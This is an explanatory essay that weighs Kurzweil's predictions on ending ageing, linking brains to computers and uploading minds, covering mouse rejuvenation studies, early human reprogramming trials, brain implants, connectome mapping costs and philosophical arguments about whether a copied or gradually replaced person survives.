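De Grey proposes leaving the body's chemistry alone and periodically repairing the damage it causes, much as a mechanic keeps an old car running. He sorts the damage into seven categories, such as cells that build up when they should have died and waste that cells cannot break down. He reasons that metabolism is too complicated to redesign safely, but the list of things that go wrong is short.

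In 2004 de Grey proposed a test that he thought would convince the public. Researchers would take ordinary, healthy mice that had lived two-thirds of their normal lifespan and triple the time they had left. He thought this was highly probable within ten years, with funding of perhaps $100 million a year. Funding did not reach that level, and his present target is lower. *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation*, published by LEV Foundation, the charity where he is chief science officer, sets a goal of 12 extra months for mice that normally live 30 months, with treatment starting at 18 months, which would double their remaining life.

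The foundation's first study gave 1,000 middle-aged mice different combinations of four treatments:

- rapamycin, a drug that alters metabolism and mimics some effects of eating less
- a senolytic, which kills worn-out cells that have stopped dividing but have not died
- a gene therapy to lengthen telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes
- transplants of blood-forming stem cells from young mice.

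The last mouse died in February 2025. Mice that received all four treatments lived longer on average than untreated mice, but the oldest did not live dramatically longer, and the study missed its 12-month goal.

Much of the benefit came from rapamycin, the only one of the four treatments that does not repair damage. Among females, rapamycin alone worked almost as well as all four together. Females that got only the three repair treatments did as well as the best groups for about a year, then died off until their survival matched that of untreated mice. The LEV Foundation takes this as a sign that repair works but wears off, and wants to repeat the doses next time. Among males, however, the full combination beat rapamycin alone for most of the study. The senolytic probably broke down in the gut, so the experiment was not a fair test of it.

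In 2004, de Grey argued that treatments that imitate a restricted diet should add about the same absolute amount of time in long-lived species as in short-lived ones. A gain of a few months, which is large for a mouse, would be very small for a person. If he is right, the most successful part of his own experiment is also the least likely to help people much.

He told The Signal (2025) that for treatments started in middle age, researchers keep getting stuck at a lifespan gain of about four months, which they "could do" 50 years ago. *Targeting multiple hallmarks of mammalian aging with combinations of interventions* (2024) reports that the largest gain from any single change is just under 50 per cent. That gain occurred in dwarf mice with a gene disabled from birth, so it cannot be reproduced by treating an animal that is already old.

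The foundation has designed a second study with 2,000 mice and eight treatments, but needs about $5 million to run it. That is a tiny fraction of what AI companies spend, so lack of money is a reasonable explanation for part of the delay.

Mutations that build up in the body's cells might limit lifespan even if medicine removed every other cause of ageing. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (2026) models this case and estimates a median lifespan of between 146 and 194 years. The model assumes that nobody replaces organs or slows the mutations, so it does not rule out escape velocity. But it implies that people could not reach 1,000 by repairing only the other causes of ageing.

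### Making old cells young

Partial reprogramming has attracted more money and attention. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka found that switching on four genes could return an adult cell to an embryo-like state, from which it can become almost any type of cell. That would be disastrous in a working organ, since a heart needs heart cells. Researchers therefore try to switch on some of the genes briefly, so that a cell recovers its youthful function but remains the same type of cell.

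Researchers at the company Rejuvenate Bio reported in 2024 that the method had doubled the remaining life of very old mice, from about 9 weeks to about 18. The mice were already 124 weeks old, so the doubling added only about 9 weeks to their lives.

The first human trial began this year. Life Biosciences, co-founded by the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair, received permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in January, Fortune reported. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) announced the first patient in June. The treatment, ER-100, is for two diseases that damage the optic nerve. Doctors inject one eye with a harmless virus carrying the genes, and the patient then takes a common antibiotic, doxycycline, every day for eight weeks. The genes are active only while the patient takes the antibiotic.

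In October the company presented results from three patients with glaucoma. Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, reports that the treatment appears safe and that two of the three show early signs of better vision. DeepTech's Chinese report, *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体* (2026), adds that all three received the lowest dose and were assessed on day 56, when their course of antibiotics was due to end. It is therefore too early to know whether the improvement lasts without the antibiotics.

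Three patients are too few to show that the treatment works, because scores on visual field tests vary from one visit to the next and often improve with practice. The safety result is more useful, because the main fear is that reprogramming goes too far and causes cancer. However, eight weeks is a short time for a cancer to appear. The company plans to treat up to 18 people.

Success would be wonderful for people with glaucoma, whose lost sight doctors cannot now restore, but it would be a long way from rejuvenating a whole person. The eye is small and easy to inject, and doctors can treat one eye and compare it with the other. Reprogramming a whole body would require the right dose in hundreds of cell types at once. The cancer cell biologist A. M. Shorrocks, a co-author of *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), doubts that this or any other prominent proposal can let people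 live as long as they like. The LEV Foundation, which plans to include reprogramming in its next mouse study, points out that a rejuvenated cell would still be surrounded by stiffened tissue that reprogramming does not repair.

### Drugs designed by AI

Kurzweil told BBC Science Focus that AI was already speeding up drug discovery, and he is right. One of the best-documented cases is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by about 20 in the placebo group.

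Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate drug, a stage that often takes several years. It had its candidate in early 2021 and published the results of that 12-week trial four years later. A larger trial then has to show that the benefit is real and lasts. Even if AI had done the design work in an afternoon, patients would get the drug less than two years sooner.

### How long a trial has to take

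This delay is extreme for ageing treatments because they are supposed to change how long people live. The LEV Foundation's mouse study took two years, and people live more than thirty times as long as mice.

Suppose a new treatment cuts the risk of death by 10 per cent, about the improvement de Grey needs every year. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would have to continue until about 2,800 participants had died. At 70, about 2 per cent of people die each year. Even with 20,000 volunteers of that age, half of them on a placebo, the trial would take six or seven years.

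A trial could show the effect of a more powerful treatment sooner. If the treatment halved the risk of death, about 65 deaths would be enough to show this, and that many would occur among 2,000 volunteers in roughly two years. So trials need not delay a real breakthrough for decades. They are a much bigger obstacle to the steady series of modest improvements that Kurzweil's exponential curves suggest.

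Side effects can also take years to appear. According to the trial's listing on Veeva, a directory of clinical trials, doctors will follow the ER-100 patients for up to five years, which could mean until mid-2031 for a patient treated in June 2026. Kurzweil's date therefore leaves time for about one round of such follow-up, starting from treatments that exist now. AI could help find better candidates and run many trials at once, but it cannot speed up five years of follow-up.

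Kurzweil's answer is simulated trials, which could model ten years of a patient's life in hours. According to MIT News, he predicted at MIT that such "digital trials" will replace human ones.

Regulators already accept simulation in at least one field. In 2008 the FDA agreed that researchers designing an artificial pancreas, which measures blood sugar and delivers insulin automatically, could test their software on 300 simulated patients with diabetes instead of on animals. This saved years of work, but it was possible because scientists understood how insulin and sugar interact well enough to describe it with equations. The researchers still had to test the devices on people.

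Ageing involves nearly every process in the body, and scientists do not have equations for most of them. An AI might learn to predict the results without equations, as language models learned to write without a theory of grammar. But it would need training data, and researchers would have to check its predictions. For a familiar kind of drug, they could test the AI on past trials whose results were left out of that data. Whole-body reprogramming has no past trials, so researchers could check a ten-year prediction only by following the first people to take the treatment for ten years.

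Simulation could therefore shorten the later rounds of testing much more than the first. That is a reason to take seriously the possibility of escape velocity later in the century, particularly if AI becomes far better at biology than people. But it gives little support to the 2032 date, because no treatment has yet been shown to slow ageing in people, and a first success would have to lead to a second before its benefits ran out.

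Some diligent people will not wait for proof that a treatment works, just as Kurzweil did not wait for proof before taking his pills. One of them could take an untested treatment in 2032 that later turned out to add 20 years to their life. They would then have been right to take it, but in 2032 neither they nor their doctors could tell it apart from a treatment that did nothing or one that would give them cancer in 2040.

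## Can brains be joined to computers or copied into them?

The merger Kurzweil predicts requires a connection between brains and computers, and people who live long enough to use it. He expects robots in the brain's capillaries to make this connection at billions of points in the 2030s. The neocortex, which he wants to extend, has about 16 billion neurons, so a billion contacts would provide one for every 16 neurons. The brain implant made by Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, has 1,024 electrodes, about a millionth of the billion needed for that ratio.

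Fewer contacts might suffice if Kurzweil is right that the neocortex is a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognizers. If the link had to reach only the most abstract 1 per cent of them, three million contacts would be enough, about 3,000 times as many as Neuralink has.

If past trends continue, neither number will be reached in the 2030s. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the amount of data researchers can record from neurons at once has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) puts the growth at a thousandfold over 40 years. At those rates, a 3,000-fold increase would take 30 to 46 years and a millionfold increase 51 to 80. The records also come from laboratory animals, on which researchers can use methods too invasive for people. A new method could still beat the trend, as optical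 imaging did when it let researchers watch up to a million mouse neurons at once.

### What implants can do

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain or writes signals into it. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down by an accident, became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. Vance describes in *The Merge* how a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. Arbaugh, who used to work a screen with a stick held in his mouth, can now move a cursor by thinking about moving it. Many of the threads later slipped out of his brain, but he still reached 8 bits per second on a test of selecting squares in a grid, compared with about 10 for Neuralink's engineers using a mouse.

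Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants by November 2026. The FDA had just approved Neuralink's first pivotal trial, the late-stage trial a company needs before it can sell a device.

| Group | People with the implant | Electrodes | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | More than 30 (November 2026) | 1,024 | Cursor control at 8 bits per second |
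| Synchron | 10 (late 2025) | 16 | 14 to 20 characters a minute, with an eye tracker to move the cursor |
| Paradromics | None long-term (late 2025) | 421 | None yet in people |
| UC Davis | One man in its speech study | 256 | 56 words a minute |
| UC San Francisco | One woman in its speech study | 253 | 78 words a minute, about a quarter of them wrong |

Synchron avoids opening the skull by passing its electrodes up the jugular vein on a stent, a small mesh tube, into a large vein beside the motor cortex. Paradromics tested its device in a patient for about ten minutes during epilepsy surgery in 2025, and that November the FDA approved a longer trial to restore speech.

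The man in the UC Davis study has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. When he tries to speak, software turns the activity of his motor cortex into words. By 2025 he had used the system for more than 4,800 hours, mostly at home. He now communicates slightly faster than a typical typist. A Finnish analysis of 168,000 people, cited in The New York Times (2024), found an average typing speed of 51 words a minute. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute.

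This is a wonderful result for someone who could no longer make himself understood, but it does not overcome Bostrom's objection that healthy people have little reason to risk brain surgery. Every human trial on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page is for people who have lost a function, such as movement, speech or sight. Arbaugh's implant only detects the movements he intends. He uses AI through a screen, like everyone else, although Vance writes that he would have it "fused right into his brain".

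No brain-computer interface has yet made a healthy person more capable than they are with a keyboard and mouse. Headsets that need no surgery are much worse than either. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a 2026 study, people pointing at targets managed less than half a bit per second with the headset and about 5 or 6 with the mouse.

Electrical stimulation comes closest to being an exception. In 2022, researchers at Boston University passed weak currents through the scalps of healthy people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes a day over four days, and their recall of word lists improved for at least a month. The enhancement was modest and did not involve connecting anyone's brain to a computer.

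Writing signals into the nervous system is harder than reading them. The best recent result comes from PRIMA, a chip with 378 light-sensitive pixels that sits under the retina and receives images from a camera in a pair of glasses. Of 32 patients tested after a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart. Neuralink plans to write images directly into the visual cortex and has put its first such implant into a blind cat called Kaya.

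### Companies that want healthy customers

Several newer companies hope to sell to healthy people, so they are looking for ways to avoid surgery on brain tissue. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, announced $252 million of funding in January 2026, some of it from OpenAI. It wants to attach molecules to neurons and communicate with them by ultrasound, but it had no product at the time.

Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, made through the intact skull. The company wants to build a general-purpose "mind interface" by tracking blood flow, which rises where neurons are active. It expects to measure about a million separate points. However, each point would average the activity of thousands of neurons, and blood flow responds a second or more after they fire. The method also can only read brain activity,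 not alter it. Bridge Neurotech, which also works on ultrasound, has raised $13.5 million, according to Constantin's *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026).

Neuralink has looked for a way around the limits of its threads, each of which displaces brain tissue. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which neurons grown outside the body are laid on the surface of the cortex. These neurons would grow into the brain and form connections, and the device would record their activity with a camera or electrodes and stimulate them with light. This could in principle provide far more contacts than wires, but a patent does not show that the design works.

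### Ten bits per second

A faster connection may not help much if people have little to send through it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. For example, an expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

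Finger speed does not seem to be what holds people back. In one competition, players study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so a player who memorises one takes in 65 bits. A record holder memorised the cube in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. By comparison, the light-sensitive cells of one eye can send more than a billion bits per second.

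Musk has said of communicating with computers by hand, "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." Zheng and Meister call the feeling behind this the "Musk illusion". They argue that because we could think any of a thousand thoughts in the next second, we feel as though we could think them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, which a telephone could handle.

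The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits per second if you count its sounds and about 13 if you count its words. Zheng and Meister's own table lists reading at 28 to 45. But even 50 bits per second would be tiny compared with what the senses take in.

Other critics think the estimate is incomplete. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that including the unconscious signals we use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument about conscious tasks convincing. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, stresses experience. If a player throws a basketball at the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and at the right hoop when it shows a dog, each throw expresses one bit, but seeing the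 picture and making the shot involve far more information and provide most of the fun. Angle's company, Paradromics, has a commercial interest in high data rates, but he is right that people who have lost their sight want to see, not just hear a description.

He also points out that a device may have to record a lot of data to extract a little information. A speed camera needs a sharp image to read a number plate, even though the number is only a few characters long. So a low information rate in behaviour does not mean that 16 electrodes are enough.

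*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) accepts that a faster stream of thought might exist inside the brain, since all the measurements come from people using their bodies. But an interface that picked up every half-formed word would not be communicating for its user, who still has to choose which words to express. Stanford researchers ran into this problem in 2025 when they decoded some of the words that paralysed volunteers only imagined saying. They tested a password that a volunteer had to think of before the system would decode anything.

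These arguments count heavily against Musk's hope of communicating much faster, but less against Kurzweil's hope of thinking better. Bits per second measure how fast people make choices, not how good those choices are. A beginner and a world champion choosing among 32 legal chess moves each express at most five bits. Kurzweil also wants to connect the cloud to the brain's internal thinking process, where data rates may be much higher. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of the brain. At 10 bits per second each, which is Zheng and Meister's estimate for a single cortical neuron, they could carry up to two billion bits per second.

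A link like that might make the cloud part of someone's mind in a way that a phone is not. But it would need about as many contacts as Kurzweil first proposed, and nobody knows whether an adult brain could learn to use it.

### Robots in the capillaries

Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley disagreed about whether the kind of engineering that Kurzweil's robots depend on is feasible. Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s, proposed molecular assemblers, machines that would build objects by placing reactive molecules exactly where the design required them. Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, objected in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction. He argued that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit, and that atoms would stick to them.

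Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that cells already contain molecular machines called ribosomes, which build proteins to order. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley replied that biological machines work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon. Drexler said his assemblers would work without water, using mechanical force to bring molecules together.

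Ribosomes show that molecular machines are possible, but not that a machine could build a computer one molecule at a time. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such manufacturing might achieve, and called for experiments. Nobody has since built a general-purpose molecular assembler.

The other approach is to shrink ordinary electronics. In 2025 engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan announced the smallest programmable robots yet, which swim, sense temperature and run on light. At about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, they are still too big to fit through a brain capillary, which is less than 10 micrometres wide.

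Researchers have put simpler devices into animals. In 2018 a Chinese and American team injected mice with folded sheets of DNA that opened at tumours and released a clotting agent, which cut off the tumours' blood supply. These "nanorobots" had no computer and could not transmit anything. An MIT team came closer to Kurzweil's idea in 2025 by attaching electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injecting the cells into the veins of mice. The cells carried the devices across the blood-brain barrier to an inflamed spot, where the researchers used infrared light to make the devices stimulate nearby neurons.

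The MIT experiment shows that electronics can reach the brain through the bloodstream, but the devices acted as a group to stimulate a region and did not record anything. Synchron's stent also travels through a blood vessel, but it ends up in a vein roughly a thousand times as wide as a capillary.

Capillaries would bring robots close to neurons, since almost every neuron lies within about 20 micrometres of one, but robots that stayed there could block blood flow. A brain has roughly 600 kilometres of capillaries, in perhaps ten billion short segments. A billion robots the size of blood cells, each lodged in a different segment, could block a tenth of them. In mice bred to develop a form of Alzheimer's disease, white blood cells block only about 2 per cent, and when researchers cleared these blockages, blood flow and memory improved. The robots would therefore have to be much thinner than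 a blood cell, or leave the bloodstream as MIT's devices did.

Heat is another problem. The Pennsylvania and Michigan robots run on about 75 nanowatts each. A billion of them would use 75 watts, nearly four times as much as the brain, and all of it would end up as heat inside the skull. Engineers may well reduce the power, but the robots would also have to transmit what they recorded. The current ones can do this only by moving in patterns visible under a microscope.

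### Mapping a brain

In Kurzweil's 2001 essay, the same kind of robot would scan the brain from inside. He said that people could "conservatively" expect the technology by around 2030, and that complete maps of every neuron and connection in a human brain would be possible by the third decade of the century, which ends in 2030. No robot has scanned any part of a living brain from inside, and the largest complete map of an adult brain's individual connections is of a fruit fly's, which has about 140,000 neurons compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

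Researchers make these maps, called connectomes, from dead brains. They cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and use AI to trace every neuron from one slice to the next. People then correct the AI's errors. In 2025 the American MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 84,000 neurons and 500 million connections. The team had recorded the activity of many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times the size of the mapped piece.

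In 2023 the medical charity Wellcome estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. Schons gives the estimates as $200 million to $300 million for the images and $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing of neurons. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops mapping methods, calculates that correction accounts for more than 95 per cent of the total cost. Schons now thinks $100 million and five years might be enough. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, which makes the connections visible under cheaper light microscopes. They can also label neurons with different combinations of proteins to make them easier to tell apart, and better AI makes fewer tracing mistakes.

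The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, in 1986, to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion. Speed would still be a problem. Wellcome's plan for photographing a mouse brain needed 20 electron microscopes running for five years. A human brain is about 2,500 times as large, so photographing one in five years by the same method would take 50,000 microscopes.

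### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons connect but not everything about how they behave. Electron microscope images reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly a connection works or how easily a neuron fires. They also do not show how hormones and other chemicals change the activity of whole regions, or how connections change as an animal learns. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which of these details a working copy needs.

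No one has a complete working model of even the brain of the worm *C. elegans*, although it has only about 300 neurons and biologists have had its wiring map for 40 years. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons at once, for a few minutes, while the worm is held still.

The fly has given better results. In 2024 researchers at UC Berkeley built a computer model from the fly's connectome and fed signals for sugar into its taste neurons. Activity spread through the model much as it does in a real fly, and reached the neurons that control feeding. This is impressive because the model used little more than the wiring and whether each connection excites or inhibits. But most of the model's neurons stayed silent, and it did not learn, fly or court a mate.

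Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion simple neurons, about as many as a human brain has. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed. The team had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells, so the simulation did not copy any particular person's brain.

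Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces a brain's processes, from a simulation, which only produces similar behaviour. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If you asked it about a childhood memory the diary did not mention, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. By this definition, the program Kurzweil wants to build from his father's papers would be a simulation, however convincing it was.

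Schons finds it plausible that people reading him today will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within the next few decades. This would involve slicing a dead brain, not connecting a living one to a computer.

### AI came without the map

In 2001, Kurzweil argued that brain scans would supply the software for AI. His best evidence was the engineer Lloyd Watts's model of how the brain processes sound, which could identify and locate sounds in real time. Watts's company later used this work to remove background noise from calls on millions of mobile phones, so copying the brain produced something useful, but it did not produce today's AI.

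Neural networks are loosely modelled on the brain, with simple units joined by adjustable connections, and some image-recognition programs are modelled more closely on the visual cortex. But Google researchers designed the transformer, which underlies today's language models, to improve machine translation and to train quickly on graphics chips. Training sets the strengths of its connections using a mathematical procedure that the brain is not known to use. Schons compares such models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers or muscles.

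AI designers could bypass the brain, but a brain-computer link or a copy of a brain has to work with a particular person's neurons. AI can speed up the tracing of a dead brain, since correcting errors is most of the cost. Engineers still need a safe way to reach millions of neurons in a living brain, and they would have to test it in people for years before a healthy person had good reason to try it.

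## Would the enhanced or copied person still be the same person?

Kurzweil's fourth bridge, a backup of the mind, would give people immortality only if the restored copy were conscious and were the same person who was scanned. To be conscious, the copy would have to have experiences, not merely behave as if it did. An identical twin is conscious but is a different person, so you would not survive being killed just because your twin lived.

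### Patternism

Patternism is Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern of information and not the particular matter that carries it. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it flows around rocks in a stream. The water changes within milliseconds, but the pattern can last for years. The atoms in his body also keep changing while he remains the same person, so he infers that he is the pattern.

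Kurzweil overstates how fast the body replaces its atoms. In a passage from his 2005 book that appears in Nautilus, he says that neurons replace all their molecules within a month, but most neurons in the cortex keep the DNA they had around birth. His argument doesn't depend on this mistake, because the body does replace most of its matter. But it shows only that a person can outlast particular atoms, not that anything with the same pattern is that person. If someone arranged identical rocks in another river, the water there would form a second, identical pattern.

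The physicist Roger Penrose objected that nobody can copy a brain's quantum states exactly. Kurzweil answered that a copy need only be as close to the original as the original is to himself a minute later. That is a sensible standard of accuracy, since people survive the changes that a minute brings. But meeting it shows only that the copy is very similar to the original, and a very similar person can still be someone else.

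### The duplication argument

Kurzweil raised this problem himself in 2001. He imagined that someone scans his brain while he sleeps, builds a new Ray from the scan and then tells him that they no longer need his old brain. He wrote that he would wish the new Ray well but conclude that "he's not me, because I'm still here."

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the problem more formally in a 2010 paper. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an extract from that paper, imagines a man called Dave whose brain someone copies into a computer:

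1. If Dave's body survives the scan, the digital copy is not Dave.
2. If the copy is not Dave when his body survives, it is not Dave when the scan destroys his body.
3. So a scan that destroys Dave's body does not preserve Dave.

The first premise is plausible because the man who gets up from the scanner has at least as good a claim to be Dave as the copy does. If both were Dave, they would be the same person, even though one might be in pain while the other was not. The second premise is plausible because killing one man does not seem to turn another man into him.

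Some philosophers reject the second premise and hold that a person survives as whoever is most closely continuous with him, so the copy is Dave as long as no better candidate exists. But suppose the scan leaves Dave alive and he dies of a heart attack in the corridor a minute later. Whether the copy had been Dave during that minute would depend on what was happening in the corridor, which is hard to believe.

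Kurzweil accepted the argument's conclusion. In Edge's *What Is Your Question? ... Why?* (2002), he wrote that if we copy him and then destroy the original, "that's the end of me". This seriously undermines his own plan, because restoring a backup after a fatal accident would create a copy who remembered his family, but by his own reasoning Kurzweil would still be dead.

### One neuron at a time

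Kurzweil then considered a slower procedure, in which surgeons replace a few of his neurons with artificial ones that work the same way. He feels like the same man, and his friends agree. The surgeons continue, region by region, until nothing biological is left in his brain. The procedure never creates a second Ray who could dispute his claim to be the same man.

Kurzweil at first reasoned that gradually replacing his brain would kill him, because it would leave an artificial Ray and no biological brain, just as copying him and destroying the original would. But ordinary bodies also replace their parts gradually, so by this reasoning everyone is constantly dying and being replaced by someone similar. He left the puzzle unresolved in 2001. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he argued that the person survives, because identity lasts as long as the pattern continues, whatever carries it.

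We can test this answer with a case from Chalmers, in which doctors replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with artificial parts each month for 100 months. If Dave stops existing at one step, replacing one small piece of his brain kills him. But we can make the pieces smaller until each is a single neuron, and people lose neurons all the time without dying. If he stops existing gradually, he only partly survives after 50 months, although he feels and behaves as he always did. By similar reasoning, an 80-year-old would only partly be the person she was at 20. The remaining possibility is that Dave survives with a wholly artificial brain, as Kurzweil's view requires.

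But then there seems to be no reason why the replacement should take 100 months. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber describes an argument by Keith Wiley and Randal Koene that starts with surgeons replacing 1,000 neurons a second, which would take about 1,000 days. If the surgeons work slightly faster each time, there seems to be no speed at which the person would stop surviving. At the limit, they replace the whole brain at once, which hardly differs from making a copy and destroying the original. Wiley and Koene conclude that a person must survive both gradual replacement and destructive copying, or neither.

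Weber thinks the speed of replacement does matter. If mechanics replace your car's parts over many years, you still have the same car, but if they replace every part overnight, you have a new one. He argues that an object persists when its earlier states cause its later ones, and that a new part needs time to become part of the object that does the causing. In his simplified model of an object with 100 parts, each new part takes three units of time to settle in. If one part changes per unit of time, 97 settled parts are always present, compared with 85 if five change and 70 if ten change. If all the parts change at once, no settled parts remain, so the old object has ended and a new one has begun.

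So replacing a brain gradually can matter even if the end state is the same, because identity depends on history. Even a perfect forgery of a painting is not the original. But this means that examining the finished brain could not show whether Dave had survived. A man who had survived gradual replacement would have the same memories as one who had merely taken Dave's place, and each would sincerely say that he was Dave.

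Weber also doesn't say how long an artificial neuron takes to become part of the brain. If it does so as soon as it exchanges signals with its neighbours, replacing a whole brain in a few minutes might be slow enough to preserve the person. He accepts that there may be no sharp boundary between slow enough and too fast, just as no single grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap. That is philosophically reasonable, but it would not help a patient choose between a week-long procedure and an hour-long one.

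Gradual replacement can also produce two candidates for the original person. Thomas Hobbes imagined someone who saved every old plank as a ship was repaired and then built a ship from them. Surgeons could likewise save Dave's neurons and rebuild his old brain. One man would then have the unbroken history, and the other would have the original parts.

### Parfit on what matters

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that we should stop asking which of two copies is the original person, because identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons move each half of your brain into a new body, and both halves work. If only one transplant had succeeded, you would have survived as that person. But when both succeed, neither person can be you, because they are two different people and you have no reason to favour one of them. Yet a double success can hardly be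 as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, the chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person to someone later, and you can have that with two people.

Chalmers thinks the best reply to the duplication argument is that Dave lives on, in the relevant sense, as both the man and the copy, even though he is not identical to both.

Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* makes Derek Parfit's view of survival hard to accept. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable condition that could destroy his mind, so he pays a company to copy his brain into an android. He expects to wake up as the android, but he gets up from the scanner in the same body, with the same condition. The android takes over his name and property, and Jake lives out his days on the moon. Parfit would say that Jake has lost much less than he thinks, because someone continuous with him will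 go on living. Jake's despair does not refute this, since the ordinary fear of death could be mistaken. But most people who pay for immortality want to avoid being in Jake's position, and they would still be in it even if Parfit were right.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive being copied or uploaded. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 38 per cent leaned towards thinking that a person would survive a teleporter that rebuilt them from new matter, while 31 per cent leaned towards thinking the person would die. In a 2020 survey, about 27 per cent leaned towards thinking that a person would survive uploading, and 54 per cent that the person would die. Chalmers is "reasonably confident" that people could survive gradual uploading, but would hesitate to undergo a procedure that destroyed his brain all at once.

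### Schneider's case against merging

Susan Schneider uses Jake's story in *Artificial You* (2019) to argue that having the same pattern is not enough to make someone the same person. She suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. Jake's path runs from the laboratory to the moon, but to become the android he would have to jump instantly from one body to another. Patternists who add this requirement can explain why only one of the two is Jake, but they have to give up uploading as a way to survive.

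The requirement does not rule out a gradual merger, in which the brain stays where it is while its parts change. Schneider also worries that microchips might not support consciousness, and that after too many changes, the person who remains may not be you. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, an interview with Horgan, she imagines a shop that hopes to sell a bundle called "Merge", which would move all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. During that time, the customer might die without the customer or anyone else noticing.

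Her second worry is particularly awkward for Kurzweil because he thinks a person is a pattern, and his merger would change that pattern enormously. Anyone who holds this view has to worry about every large change to the pattern, while someone who thinks she is her brain can expect to survive any change of character as long as the brain lives. Chalmers thinks a person could survive a complete redesign if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. A mind that grew a thousandfold as soon as it connected to the cloud might not meet that condition.

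### Would the copy be conscious?

In an April 1999 review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Searle challenged the assumption that the copy would be conscious. He accepted everything Kurzweil said about the growth of computing power but called it irrelevant. He wrote that a computer model of digestion does not digest anything, and that nobody would try to stuff a pizza into one. He thought it was equally mistaken to suppose that a computer becomes conscious by simulating the processes of a conscious brain.

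Searle based this on his Chinese Room argument of 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to look up which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those he receives. If the book is good enough, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer, too, only follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

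Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books the following month. He argued that the man is only one part of the system, like a computer's central processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. He said he was proposing a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain rather than a mere simulation. He argued that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest a pizza, and that implants already did part of the brain's work for deaf people.

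Searle answered that "functionally equivalent" could mean producing the same answers as a person, or also having the thoughts that go with them. A pocket calculator is equivalent only in the first sense. He also denied Kurzweil's charge that he thought only biological brains could be conscious. He had written that other materials might produce consciousness if they had the brain's power to cause it, and he objected only to the idea that a program was enough to do so.

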